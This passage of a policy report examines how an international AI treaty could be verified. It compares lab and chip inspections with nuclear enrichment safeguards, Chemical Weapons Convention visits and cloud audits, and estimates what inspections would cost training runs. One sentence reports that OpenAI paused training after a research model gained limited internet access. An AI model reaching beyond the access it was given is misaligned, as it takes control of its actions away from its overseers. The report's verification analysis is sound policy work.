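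Alibaba and Baidu, private companies that develop AI, kept their American listings. They had more to lose by leaving and fewer state secrets in their accounts. But they could not have solved the problem alone, because the auditors needed Beijing's approval to release the papers. The ride-hailing company Didi is an example of what can happen without Beijing's approval. It listed in New York in June 2021, Chinese regulators began investigating its data within days, and it left the exchange a year later.

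The dispute supports the idea that Chinese firms would accept inspection under market pressure once their government agreed, and that Beijing would try to keep state-linked firms out of it. An AI treaty would be a harder case. An auditor's papers may embarrass a company, but they cannot help a rival build a better model, as information from an AI inspection might. Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong, so the United States cannot threaten to delist them. Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and tightened the restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. It therefore cannot use the threat of withholding those chips as leverage, although it could offer to sell more in return for inspection.

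Exits would also do more damage under an AI treaty than they do on a stock exchange. When PetroChina delisted from New York, American investors no longer needed protection from errors in its accounts. But if a state-owned lab stayed outside an AI treaty, it might be the first place American officials suspected of hiding a forbidden project.

### Why each side would wait for the other

Neither government is likely to open its labs unless the other does so at the same time. If American labs admitted Chinese inspectors while Chinese labs stayed closed, the United States would give away information and learn nothing in return. American officials would also suspect the inspectors of spying, since a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services. Chinese officials would suspect American inspectors too, especially now that the NSA plays a large part in testing models.

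Even with equal access, one country may learn more than the other. Suppose that American labs are six months ahead. A Chinese inspector who learned one good training method in San Francisco might save Chinese labs months of work, while an American inspector in Hangzhou would mostly see methods that American labs had already tried. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a country has less reason to accept monitoring if it expects its lead to become permanent, and more if it expects the lead to be brief and a surprise by the other side to be damaging. Goldstein, who doubts that China would join a pause, quotes Anthropic's warning in June that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

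Governments may also want different amounts of inspection. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements, rather than scientific calculations, about how much doubt to tolerate and how much spying to risk. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. American and Chinese negotiators might likewise agree to count chips but not to inspect labs.

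The AI Frontiers commentary is more hopeful. It argues that if the United States slowed its AI development and offered mutual inspection, China would have a strong incentive to agree, because both countries would suffer if either lost control of an AI system. If either country refused, the other could still hold it back by cutting off chip supplies or sabotaging its training runs. The commentary's main precedent is nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

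Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, up to 30 Soviet inspectors could live near a privately owned rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, and watch its gates around the clock. An equal number of Americans could do the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. The arrangement lasted 13 years. Hercules, which owned the Utah plant, accepted it because both governments had agreed. But Hercules made missile motors for the Pentagon and would have found it hard to refuse its main customer. The inspectors also mostly checked what left the plant rather than how Hercules made it.

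## Whether uranium enrichment plants kept their technology secret under inspection

Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant cannot do most of their job at the factory gates, as the Soviet inspectors in Utah could, because the machines that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. For about four decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent inspectors into the halls where these machines run, even though the machines' design is a closely guarded secret. Its record is some of the best evidence on whether a company can admit inspectors without giving away its technology.

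### Why centrifuge plants are hard to inspect

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains up to 5 per cent, and weapons about 90 per cent. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning a uranium gas very fast, so the heavier atoms move outwards. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect about a thousand in a "cascade", in which each stage passes richer gas to the next.

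Most of the enrichment needed for a bomb is already done in making reactor fuel. The industry measures enrichment effort in tonnes of separative work. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, give an idealised calculation in which one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5 tonnes of separative work starting from natural uranium, but only 1.2 starting from fuel enriched to 5 per cent. A large commercial plant can do 4,000 tonnes a year. If its operator had saved ten days' output of fuel and re-piped one eighth of the plant, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for about 17 bombs a month. Inspectors therefore need to detect re-piping quickly.

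A competitor with the centrifuge design could save years of research, and a government could use it to build a secret plant to enrich uranium for bombs. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) lists the rotors, bearings, scoops and housings as highly sensitive for both operators and national authorities. An operator's government may therefore want to keep inspectors away from these parts as much as the operator does.

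### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

For more than a decade, governments and inspectors could not agree on a standard way to inspect centrifuge plants, mainly because they disagreed about access to sensitive areas. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors who went to the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands were told they could not enter. They could work outside, he says, but from there they could not rule out that the operator was diverting uranium or enriching it further.

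In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to settle how inspectors could check enrichment plants without exposing their technology. The six were the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. The IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, also took part.

The operators' main fear was that inspectors would leave with knowledge of the technology. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) discussed a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, one of the American papers for the project. They wrote that if the operator did not have this fear, inspectors could install their own monitors and carry detectors around the building, and the operator would worry only about interruptions to its work.

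Gordon and colleagues also looked for ways to keep inspectors out of the most sensitive areas. Plant staff could service sealed monitors by swapping parts, while inspectors checked the signals from elsewhere on the site. Staff could also carry a sealed detector through the hall while the inspector waited outside and tracked its position, though Gordon and colleagues thought this might not be feasible. Radiation monitors could not confirm that the layout of the hall matched the declared design, so that still required visual inspection.

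Even close allies found it hard to agree on how much to show inspectors. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were partners in Urenco, the company that ran the Almelo plant, and tried to form a common position. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found in government papers that by late 1981 the British and Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for Almelo.

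*Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the centrifuge halls after two and a half years. All six countries, including the United States and Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, promised to apply it to their own centrifuge plants. The former IAEA official was still negotiating the details in 1985.

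### How inspectors check a hall without seeing inside the machines

Durst and colleagues describe how these visits work:

1. Before the plant opens, the operator declares its layout, and inspectors compare the declaration with the building. Reference photographs of the halls stay at the plant, in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authorities both seal.
2. Between 4 and 14 times a year, at times the country cannot predict, inspectors ask to enter a centrifuge hall. They normally expect to be inside within two hours.
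3. They compare the hall with the photographs. They look for unreported equipment that could add or remove uranium, and for cascades that someone has connected in series to enrich the gas further.
4. They measure radiation from the main pipes to find out whether the gas inside is highly enriched.
5. They may wipe surfaces and send the wipes to a laboratory, which looks for traces of highly enriched uranium.

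Staff can cover screens in two hours, but they probably can't remove new pipework and clean up afterwards. The inspectors do not see the rotors or bearings, and Durst and colleagues say they do not need to. Operators and governments generally refuse video cameras in the halls and seldom let inspectors take gas samples there.

Outside the cascade halls, inspectors weigh and test cylinders of uranium, often every month. The yearly stocktaking at a large plant can take ten inspectors five days. Enrichment plants are inspected much more than chemical plants are under the CWC, and the inspections rely on the same idea as the CWC's managed access. Durst and colleagues advise designers to run pipes where inspectors can follow them and to shield displays that could reveal how the process works.

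The Hexapartite compromise covered the production of highly enriched uranium and the theft of declared uranium, but according to *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009), it did not cover an operator that secretly brought in extra uranium, enriched it to fuel grade and took it away to finish enriching elsewhere.

### Brazil's dispute over Resende

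Brazil, which had not taken part in the Hexapartite project, was preparing in 2004 to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges developed by its navy. Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that Brazil called the machines new, proprietary and commercially sensitive. The IAEA wanted to see more of them to be sure nobody was diverting uranium to weapons. The agency already inspected ten other centrifuge facilities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004).

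When inspectors arrived in April 2004, Brazilian officials stopped them from seeing many of the centrifuge components. Arms Control Today reported that the inspectors could only stay near the plant and watch uranium arrive and leave. Brazil's foreign ministry said its proposed procedures would still give complete control over the material, including its level of enrichment. But inspectors who watch only declared deliveries could miss uranium that comes in by another route, or a pipe that takes some out.

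Inspectors at other plants could see the outside of the machines there, but Brazil also had a reason to hide the outside of its own. A casing's height roughly shows the length of the rotor inside, and an expert might learn something from that.

In October Brazil let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves but hid other components behind panels. The inspectors returned in mid-November to verify the plant's design, and Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement that month. Inspectors would see most of the plant but would still not have full access to the centrifuges, according to UPI's *Brazil And UN Come To Nuclear Agreement* (2004). MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported that Brazil could then begin enriching small amounts of uranium in a trial lasting six to eight months.

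Both sides had reasons to compromise. The plant could not start before it passed inspection, so every month of argument delayed Brazil's programme. The IAEA could probably check for the most dangerous changes by tracing the pipes, even if it could not see the centrifuges. NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* records that questions persisted after the deal.

Some critics thought Brazil was hiding where its technology came from. Arms Control Today's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions persistent rumours that Brazil's centrifuges copied a Urenco design, although the country's science minister called the technology "100 percent Brazilian". Wisconsin Project's *Brazil’s Nuclear Puzzle* argues that Brazil's secrecy was unlikely to be motivated by fear of a leak by the IAEA. It cites evidence that Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco, had helped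 Brazil.

The rumours remain unproven, but they show a weakness in any rule that lets an operator hide what it calls proprietary. An AI lab that had copied a rival's training methods would also have a strong reason to call them trade secrets.

### Newer instruments in and around the halls

Operators have since accepted some new equipment, usually on terms that limit what it reveals. The IAEA tried to close the gap in the Hexapartite approach with random inspections and a "mailbox", in which the operator files regular declarations about its uranium. Inspectors can arrive without warning and compare the latest declaration with the cylinders on the site. A trial at Urenco's plant in Gronau, Germany, showed that this could work. It required more frequent records from the operator but no closer look at its centrifuges.

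Measuring the gas as it flows poses a greater risk to secrecy, because flow data could help a competitor work out how well the centrifuges perform. Boyer and Swinhoe's team, which included IAEA staff, therefore wanted monitors to check the flow and enrichment without exposing proprietary equipment or operating conditions.

One device that came into use a few years later measures only enrichment. A detector on the outside of a pipe picks up radiation from uranium-235, while temperature and pressure readings show how much gas is inside. Goldston and colleagues explain that the monitor is fitted to a pipe serving a whole group of cascades, so it should reveal less about any one of them. The IAEA announced in January 2016 that it would use the monitor in Iran under the previous year's nuclear deal. Iran later ordered the removal of all the monitoring equipment added under that deal, according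 to The Jerusalem Post. The order was part of a wider political dispute, but inspectors can use even a device that protects trade secrets only while the government allows it.

Inspectors have also used a laser scanner to record the layout of newer plants. It captures much more detail than an inspector could remember, and Durst and colleagues stress the need to control where the images are stored. Operators that refuse a permanent camera may accept a more revealing instrument if inspectors use it only occasionally and its data are kept secure.

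### Whether inspectors leaked the designs

There is no public record of an IAEA inspector leaking a centrifuge design. An insider, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, committed the best-known theft. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that supplied Urenco's Dutch partner, and he took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Iran later began its own programme with know-how from his network, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Schaab had also learned about centrifuges at work. German authorities wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq.

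The lack of known leaks is stronger evidence of secrecy at enrichment plants than it would be in the chemical industry. A government that steals a centrifuge design has to build a plant to use it, and experts who study the machines may recognise where they came from. A small improvement passed from one commercial operator to another would be much harder to notice.

However, Khan's theft is not a fair basis for comparing the risk from employees with the risk from inspectors. He left the Netherlands in 1975, years before the Hexapartite rules let inspectors into the halls. He also had access to technical documents, while inspectors see the outsides of machines for a few hours at a time. The inspectors' clean record may be due more to their limited access than to their trustworthiness. Under whole-lab inspection, an inspector would read an AI company's code and messages, which is closer to Khan's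 access than to an IAEA inspector's.

Urenco, at least, does not seem to regard inspectors as a serious threat. The American Nuclear Society's *Decommissioned enrichment plant gets second life as safeguards training center* reports that the company has provided a site at Capenhurst in England for training inspectors and developing their equipment. The plant there is old, though, so its secrets are presumably worth less.

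### What an AI inspector could measure from outside

Inspectors can tell whether an enrichment operator has broken the rule from the share of uranium-235 in the gas, whatever the centrifuge's design, and a detector can measure that share through the wall of a pipe. The table roughly compares this with two things that AI inspectors might check.

| | Uranium enrichment | Number of AI chips | Training methods |
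|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a violation | Uranium richer than the operator declared | More chips than the operator declared | Code, data or research that the treaty bans |
| Can inspectors check it without learning the secret? | Yes, from outside the pipes | Mostly, with labels and screens covered | Hardly, because the method is the secret |
| What a cheat could do with two hours' warning | Stop the machines, but leave pipework and traces of uranium | Switch chips off, but move only a few | Delete or move files |

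Counting chips resembles checking an enrichment plant because chips are physical objects. Harack and colleagues also argue that computing hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms. Inspectors could trace the cables between chips, much as they trace the pipes between centrifuge cascades, to see whether a data center could run a very large training job. But an engineer can use software to change how a network connects its chips without moving any cables.

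A chip count is also a weaker measure of danger than an enrichment measurement. A better centrifuge may produce weapons-grade uranium faster, but a detector can still recognise the uranium. With a better training method, developers may produce a more dangerous model on the same chips, and inspectors would see no difference from outside the machines. If a treaty limited only the number of chips or the amount of computing, negotiators might have to lower the limit as methods improved.

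Enrichment companies also differ from AI labs. There are only a few large enrichment suppliers, and governments own or control much of the industry. The British and Dutch states each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies share the rest, according to SOFA Münster (2021), a German anti-nuclear group. When governments negotiated over access to Urenco's plants, they were partly negotiating over their own property. Most frontier AI labs belong to private investors, who would bear the loss if a secret got out.

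Enrichment companies in countries without nuclear weapons also had little choice, because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires those countries to accept safeguards. A company there could not lawfully run a plant and keep inspectors out. AI companies already run their data centers without any such requirement. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considered an AI version of the IAEA's inventory lists, in which operators would confidentially report all the hardware in a data center. She rated its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand the lists.

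## How much inspections would disrupt training runs and data centers

American planners studying a uranium enrichment plant in 1981 expected that an operator with no fear for its secrets would worry only about interruptions to its work. An AI company that completely trusted inspectors might still object to such interruptions. Inspectors could take up staff time, walk through halls of running machines, ask the operator to fit equipment to those machines, or make a lab stop a training run or repeat part of one. Chemical companies have long dealt with visits and paperwork under the CWC, but they have hardly ever had to fit equipment or stop work for inspectors.

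### What CWC inspections have cost chemical companies

American companies have to tell the Commerce Department what each inspection cost them. The department's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* puts the average at $11,928 over 21 inspections. That covers preparation, the visit and the report afterwards. The government spent about twice as much per inspection, $24,731, on expenses such as salaries and travel for the officials who hosted the inspectors.

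Companies are supposed to include any effect on production in these costs, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, so an average this low suggests that few plants stop work. The bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that escorts inspectors, also sends officials early at a company's request to help it prepare. It advises that a thorough opening briefing can shorten the visit.

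The department's estimate of staff time is harder to believe. It puts each inspection at 577 hours, or about 14 weeks of one person's work, which would cost about $32,600 at the department's hourly rate. By comparison, the company in the first American trial inspection spent 100 hours preparing, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The department based its estimate partly on mock inspections held before the American rules took effect, so the reported costs are probably a better guide. In March 2025 the department invited public comments on renewing its reporting requirements and received none.

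The first seven American companies inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention reported costs between $6,000 and $107,000. These figures come from *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock, 2000), testimony to a congressional subcommittee by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The office had not been able to audit the figures, and the companies had counted different things. One included a practice inspection, and another included time spent briefing executives at headquarters. Only one company suspended operations, for safety reasons, and it counted the lost business as a cost.

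The Office of Technology Assessment expected plant shutdowns to be rare, because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to cause the "least possible" disturbance. A plant can refuse a request that is unsafe or too disruptive, as long as it finds another way to satisfy the inspectors. An AI treaty could easily copy both rules.

Chemical companies complain about how often inspectors come back. ICCA (2023), the industry's global association, told a CWC review conference that the selection method led to "too many repeated inspections" at sites that had performed well. It wanted inspectors to prioritise countries that had not been inspected for a long time. It still supported the treaty, so its complaint was about how governments share out the visits. An AI lab with a clean record would probably make the same complaint, and sooner if inspectors came every month.

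None of this experience involves monitoring equipment that inspectors leave on site. The CWC allows the OPCW to use such equipment at Schedule 1 plants, but the OPCW has never done so at a commercial plant.

### How a training run stops and restarts

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model in step, exchanging results every few seconds or tens of seconds. If one chip fails, the others usually have to stop. The system therefore saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, which is a copy of the unfinished model and whatever else it needs to continue. After a failure, recovery goes roughly like this:

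1. The system detects the failure and replaces the faulty machine, often with a spare.
2. It restarts the training software and reconnects the chips.
3. It loads the last checkpoint.
4. The chips repeat the work they had done since that checkpoint.

*Leto* (2026) describes a test on 64 chips in which all this took 88 seconds. The chips spent 53 of those seconds repeating lost work. Larger systems take longer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a run of 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, which had to recover 103 times, or almost five times a day. Training typically resumed after 9.7 minutes, but took 34 minutes to get back to 90 per cent of full speed.

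Interruptions to training runs have been routine for years. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or to change the settings or data. Significant manual work was needed only three times, and the chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

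ByteDance spent 97 per cent of a three-month run on 9,600 chips on productive training, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company's system detects a lost chip in 10 seconds, where standard software would wait about ten minutes.

Failures become a much bigger problem in the largest runs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, expect a failure every 18 minutes in a run on 100,000 GPUs (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). Restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44 per cent of the time, for training.

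Their solution is to divide the chips into groups of several thousand. Each group holds its own copy of the model and trains on a different part of the data. When a chip fails, its group goes offline while the others keep training. When the group returns, it copies the latest state of the model from them. After measuring recovery times on about 98,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues calculated that this raises the share of time spent on useful training to 80 per cent.

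The same design could make inspections less disruptive. Because Meta keeps each group within one building or one zone of a building, an operator could take a single group offline for inspectors while the rest kept training. A lab also could not plausibly claim that one more restart would ruin a training run that already restarts several times a day.

### What a stop would cost

The direct cost of an interruption is roughly:

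cost = chips × price per chip-hour × hours × share of capacity lost + restart losses

Suppose, for illustration, that a data center has 100,000 chips and that an hour of each chip's time is worth $2.50. An inspection that stopped every chip for 24 hours would cost 100,000 × $2.50 × 24, or $6 million. If it took only 2 per cent of the chips offline for the same period, perhaps so that staff could open some servers and show inspectors the serial numbers, it would cost $120,000.

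The $2.50 price is a little low for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. In October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For newer chips, $2.50 is far too low. Nvidia's B200 was priced at $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the full stop would cost about $22.8 million and the partial one about $457,000.

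Restart losses depend on how much warning the operator gets. With notice, it can save a checkpoint just before the stop, so it repeats no work and loses only the time it takes to restart. If the 100,000 chips stood idle for 10 minutes and then averaged half speed for 34 minutes, which is a guess based on the Beam run, the loss would be about $110,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour, nearly as much as losing 2 per cent of the chips for a day.

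A run of this size loses far more to ordinary faults than it would to inspections. Even with the improved method from Salpekar and colleagues, 20 per cent of the time is wasted, which would cost $1.2 million a day in the example. When Meta trained Llama 3, midday heat alone changed the training speed by 1 to 2 per cent.

### Equipment on running machines

Unlike an inspection visit, a device that slows the chips keeps costing money for as long as it is installed. In the example, a 1 per cent slowdown would cost $21.9 million a year, more than the cost of three complete 24-hour stops.

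Installing the equipment would be cheaper. If engineers had to switch off each chip for four hours to fit a network tap, the lost time would be worth $1 million. The loss would be the same whether they did all the chips at once or in groups, but working in groups would let the rest of the run continue. The operator could reduce the loss by fitting the taps during planned maintenance or while building the data center.

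Re-running part of a lab's work on a trusted cluster would not stop the original run, because the cluster has its own chips. But the original run could be slower if inspectors required the re-run to match it exactly. Salpekar and colleagues make training exactly repeatable on single servers to find faulty ones, but to do so they have to turn off some optimisations that speed up training. A lab would much rather have inspectors accept small differences than train that way for months.

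*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses measures that range from harmless to very disruptive. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and setting up security cameras, all without touching the machines. Another proposal would attach a secure processor to each chip, possibly in a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. An operator would want strong evidence that false alarms were rare before fitting such cases to 100,000 chips.

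Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside. Companies could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but could not use them efficiently in a large training run. For a company that rents out chips for training, this would be much worse than an interruption, because it would end that part of the business. But a company that objected to the limit would be objecting to a ban on large training runs.

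### Data centers with other customers

A lab that stops its own training run for an inspection mostly harms itself. A cloud provider may have hundreds of customers in the same building, many of them unconnected to frontier AI, and an inspection that interrupted service could harm them too. For example, a hospital could lose access to its records during an inspection of another customer's chips.

Cloud contracts usually promise that a service will be available for a certain share of each month, and give customers a credit on their bill if it isn't. A promise of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A 24-hour stop would bring availability down to 96.7 per cent. The credit doesn't account for the business a customer loses during the stop, which might be much larger, or for the provider's loss if the customer leaves.

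Providers could avoid most of this disruption with enough notice, since they can move many customers' work to other machines before inspectors arrive. The CWC's notice periods of one to five days would often be long enough, but the two hours that enrichment plants get would not. Longer notice would make a chip count only slightly less reliable, because an operator would struggle to remove thousands of chips unseen in a couple of days. It would be a bigger problem if inspectors wanted to catch a forbidden training run in progress, because the operator could stop the run before they arrived.

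Treaties and contracts could also settle who pays for the disruption. Many contracts already excuse a provider for events outside its control, and providers could add compulsory inspections to those events. That would protect the provider but leave customers with the loss, so some customers might move to a country without inspections.

Sudden stops can also affect the electricity supply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that a data center's power use can jump or fall by tens of megawatts when all the chips in a big training run start or stop together. If inspectors needed to stop a run, they should let the operator wind it down gradually.

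### Delay in a race

The formula also leaves out the risk that a rival will release a model first, which may be a frontier lab's biggest worry. Losing a day of training may delay a release by a day. The value of that day depends on how close the lab's rivals are, so nobody can calculate it from the price of chips.

Inspections would do less harm to a lab's competitive position if its rivals had to accept them too. Random selection would spread the delays fairly evenly among labs over several years, but an inspection could still fall in the week before a lab's major release. A treaty could let each lab postpone a visit by a few days once a year. Interviews could also slow a lab down even if its chips kept running, because inspectors would most want to question the few people who understand a training run best.

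OpenAI accepted much longer delays in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported at the time. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Leaving chips idle for those eleven days would cost $66 million in the example above. OpenAI's actual loss could have been very different, partly because it may have used the chips for other work.

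The pauses are good evidence that a leading lab can survive a stop of a week or two while competing with other labs, but weaker evidence that it would let someone else order one. OpenAI stopped to deal with its own safety problem and decided when to start again. An inspector would choose a time that suited the inspection, and might find nothing wrong.

### When disruption would be a good reason to refuse

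The table applies the formula to the same 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour. Together they would earn about $2.2 billion a year.

| Inspection | Rough direct cost | Is disruption a good reason to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day visit to read records and count chips, with 2 per cent of the chips offline | $240,000 | No |
| Fitting devices, with each chip off for four hours | $1 million, once | No, if the operator can choose the dates |
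| Full stop for 24 hours | $6 million, plus a restart | Yes, if it happens often or without notice |
| Devices or settings that slow all the chips by 1 per cent | $21.9 million a year | Yes, unless engineers can remove the slowdown |
| Full stop in a building shared with other customers | $6 million, plus their losses | Yes |

The two-day visit would cost about 0.01 per cent of the data center's yearly income. Disruption would therefore be a very weak reason for a company to refuse to let inspectors count its chips, though the company might still have good reasons to worry about secrecy.

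Disruption is a serious objection when inspectors need to stop whole training runs, shut down shared buildings or leave behind equipment that slows the chips. Negotiators could address much of this objection by capping the hours of computing lost each year, inspecting one group of chips at a time and paying for losses above the cap. Whole-lab inspection would barely affect the chips, but it would take up researchers' time all year. A lab could reasonably ask for a limit on interviews before agreeing to it.

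## Whether existing audits of cloud providers and AI labs are a precedent

Cloud providers already let outsiders into their data centers. Auditors come every year to check locks, passwords and backups, and European financial regulators can now inspect some providers on site. AI labs face fewer checks, although new laws are adding some. Whether companies would see an international inspection as just another audit depends on who sends the inspectors, what they check and what the company gets in return.

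### Audits that companies buy

Most cloud audits exist because customers want them. A bank needs to know that a provider will protect its data, but the provider can't let thousands of customers inspect its facilities, so it hires an auditor and shares the results with all of them. Customers depend heavily on these results because they often can't see much of a provider's security, a problem Liber (2026) describes in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain*.

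Three schemes are especially common. SOC 2 is an American type of audit in which an accounting firm tests a company's security controls, usually over 3 to 12 months. The auditor might pick 25 people who left the company during that time and check how quickly each lost access to its systems. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use. Its strictest level has about 400 security requirements, and providers must keep reporting weaknesses after approval.

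| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The company | The company, normally from accredited certifiers | The company, normally from accredited assessors; federal officials then decide |
| What the company opens | Security records, systems and staff interviews | Security policies, risk assessments and proof that staff follow them | Detailed security plans and systems, which assessors also try to break into |
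| Does anyone enter the data center? | Often, if the company runs its own | Usually a sample of sites | Usually a sample of sites |
| What happens after a failure | The report lists the problem, and customers may leave | The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate | Officials can demand repairs, or refuse or withdraw approval |

At a data center, these auditors check things like fences, badge readers, cameras and how staff destroy old disks, which they can do without reading customers' files. They may never visit a lab that rents its computing, because the lab can leave the data center out of its own SOC 2 report and refer customers to the cloud provider's. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports.

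Other countries have similar schemes. Germany's C5 works much like SOC 2, and the provider hires the auditor. Australia's IRAP uses assessors endorsed by the country's signals intelligence agency. France's SecNumCloud also limits foreign ownership, to protect data from foreign governments. American hyperscalers cannot meet that condition themselves, so Google and Microsoft supply technology to French-controlled companies that can.

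Some customers inspect cloud providers themselves. European banks and insurers have formed a group that audits the largest providers jointly, so that each provider hosts one team instead of dozens. These audits are good evidence that a cloud company can let auditors from several firms and countries examine its operations without exposing other customers' data.

A certificate does not guarantee good security, however. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. Microsoft had passed audits under all three schemes. A US government review board later called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, but Microsoft remained one of the government's main suppliers. Officials are unlikely to withdraw approval from a provider that is so hard to replace.

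### European financial regulators in the data center

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is the closest existing case to CWC-style inspection of data centers. European banks and insurers rely on a few technology companies, and a failure at one could disrupt payments in many countries at once. DORA therefore lets regulators inspect the most important suppliers directly, without accusing them of anything.

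In November 2025 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designated 19 suppliers as critical. The law firm TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, along with data center operators and telecoms companies. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

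The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) describes an inspection roughly like this:

1. The regulators assess each supplier's risks once a year and send it a plan of their work. The supplier can warn them about effects on customers outside finance.
2. They issue a decision that states the purpose and start date of the inspection. They give reasonable notice unless there is an emergency or notice would defeat the purpose.
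3. A team of EU and national officials visits the site. It can examine any systems, devices and data that help to serve financial firms, and can seal rooms or records.
4. The supplier checks the report for errors and discusses the main findings with the team.
5. Within three months, the regulators issue recommendations. The supplier then has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't.

The law, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets daily fines for suppliers that refuse to cooperate, of up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A company with $100 billion in yearly revenue could pay about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million in total. That is half a per cent of its yearly revenue, so a hyperscaler with something important to hide could afford it. Regulators may also order banks to stop using the supplier, which is a bigger threat than the fines.

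Suppliers have more freedom after the inspection, because the recommendations are not binding and there is no fine for rejecting them. But the regulators must publicly name a supplier whose explanation they find insufficient, and as a last resort they can order banks to suspend their use of its services.

DORA also has some advantages over the CWC. A supplier can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review the decision to inspect it, whereas a chemical company would struggle to sue the OPCW. Suppliers pay the full cost of oversight through fees based on their turnover. An AI inspectorate with similar funding would not run short of money if one government stopped paying its dues, although it might hesitate to upset the companies that paid it most.

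The regulators' powers are much weaker outside the EU. They may inspect an American data center only if they cannot do their job from within the EU and the site helps to serve European financial firms. The company must consent, and the American authorities must not object. Inspectors can then enter, copy records and interview willing staff, but they cannot seal anything or summon the company's representatives. If they cannot inspect the site, they have to rely on the documents they have. Regulators' control over cloud providers could therefore still be limited, as *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported.

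This is a serious gap in DORA as a model for AI, because many of the largest AI data centers are in the United States. A company's refusal is final under DORA, but if a company refuses a routine CWC inspection, American law lets officials get a warrant.

### How cloud companies responded to the law

Cloud companies mostly accepted the idea of direct oversight and argued about its terms, much as chemical companies did. Google Cloud publicly welcomed DORA in 2022. Trade associations for American technology companies were more concerned about how the law would treat suppliers based outside the EU. The European Commission's 2020 draft would have stopped banks from using a critical supplier with no establishment in the EU. The final law lets them use one if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. European banks also wanted to keep their American suppliers, so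 the cloud companies' lobbying was probably only part of the reason for the change.

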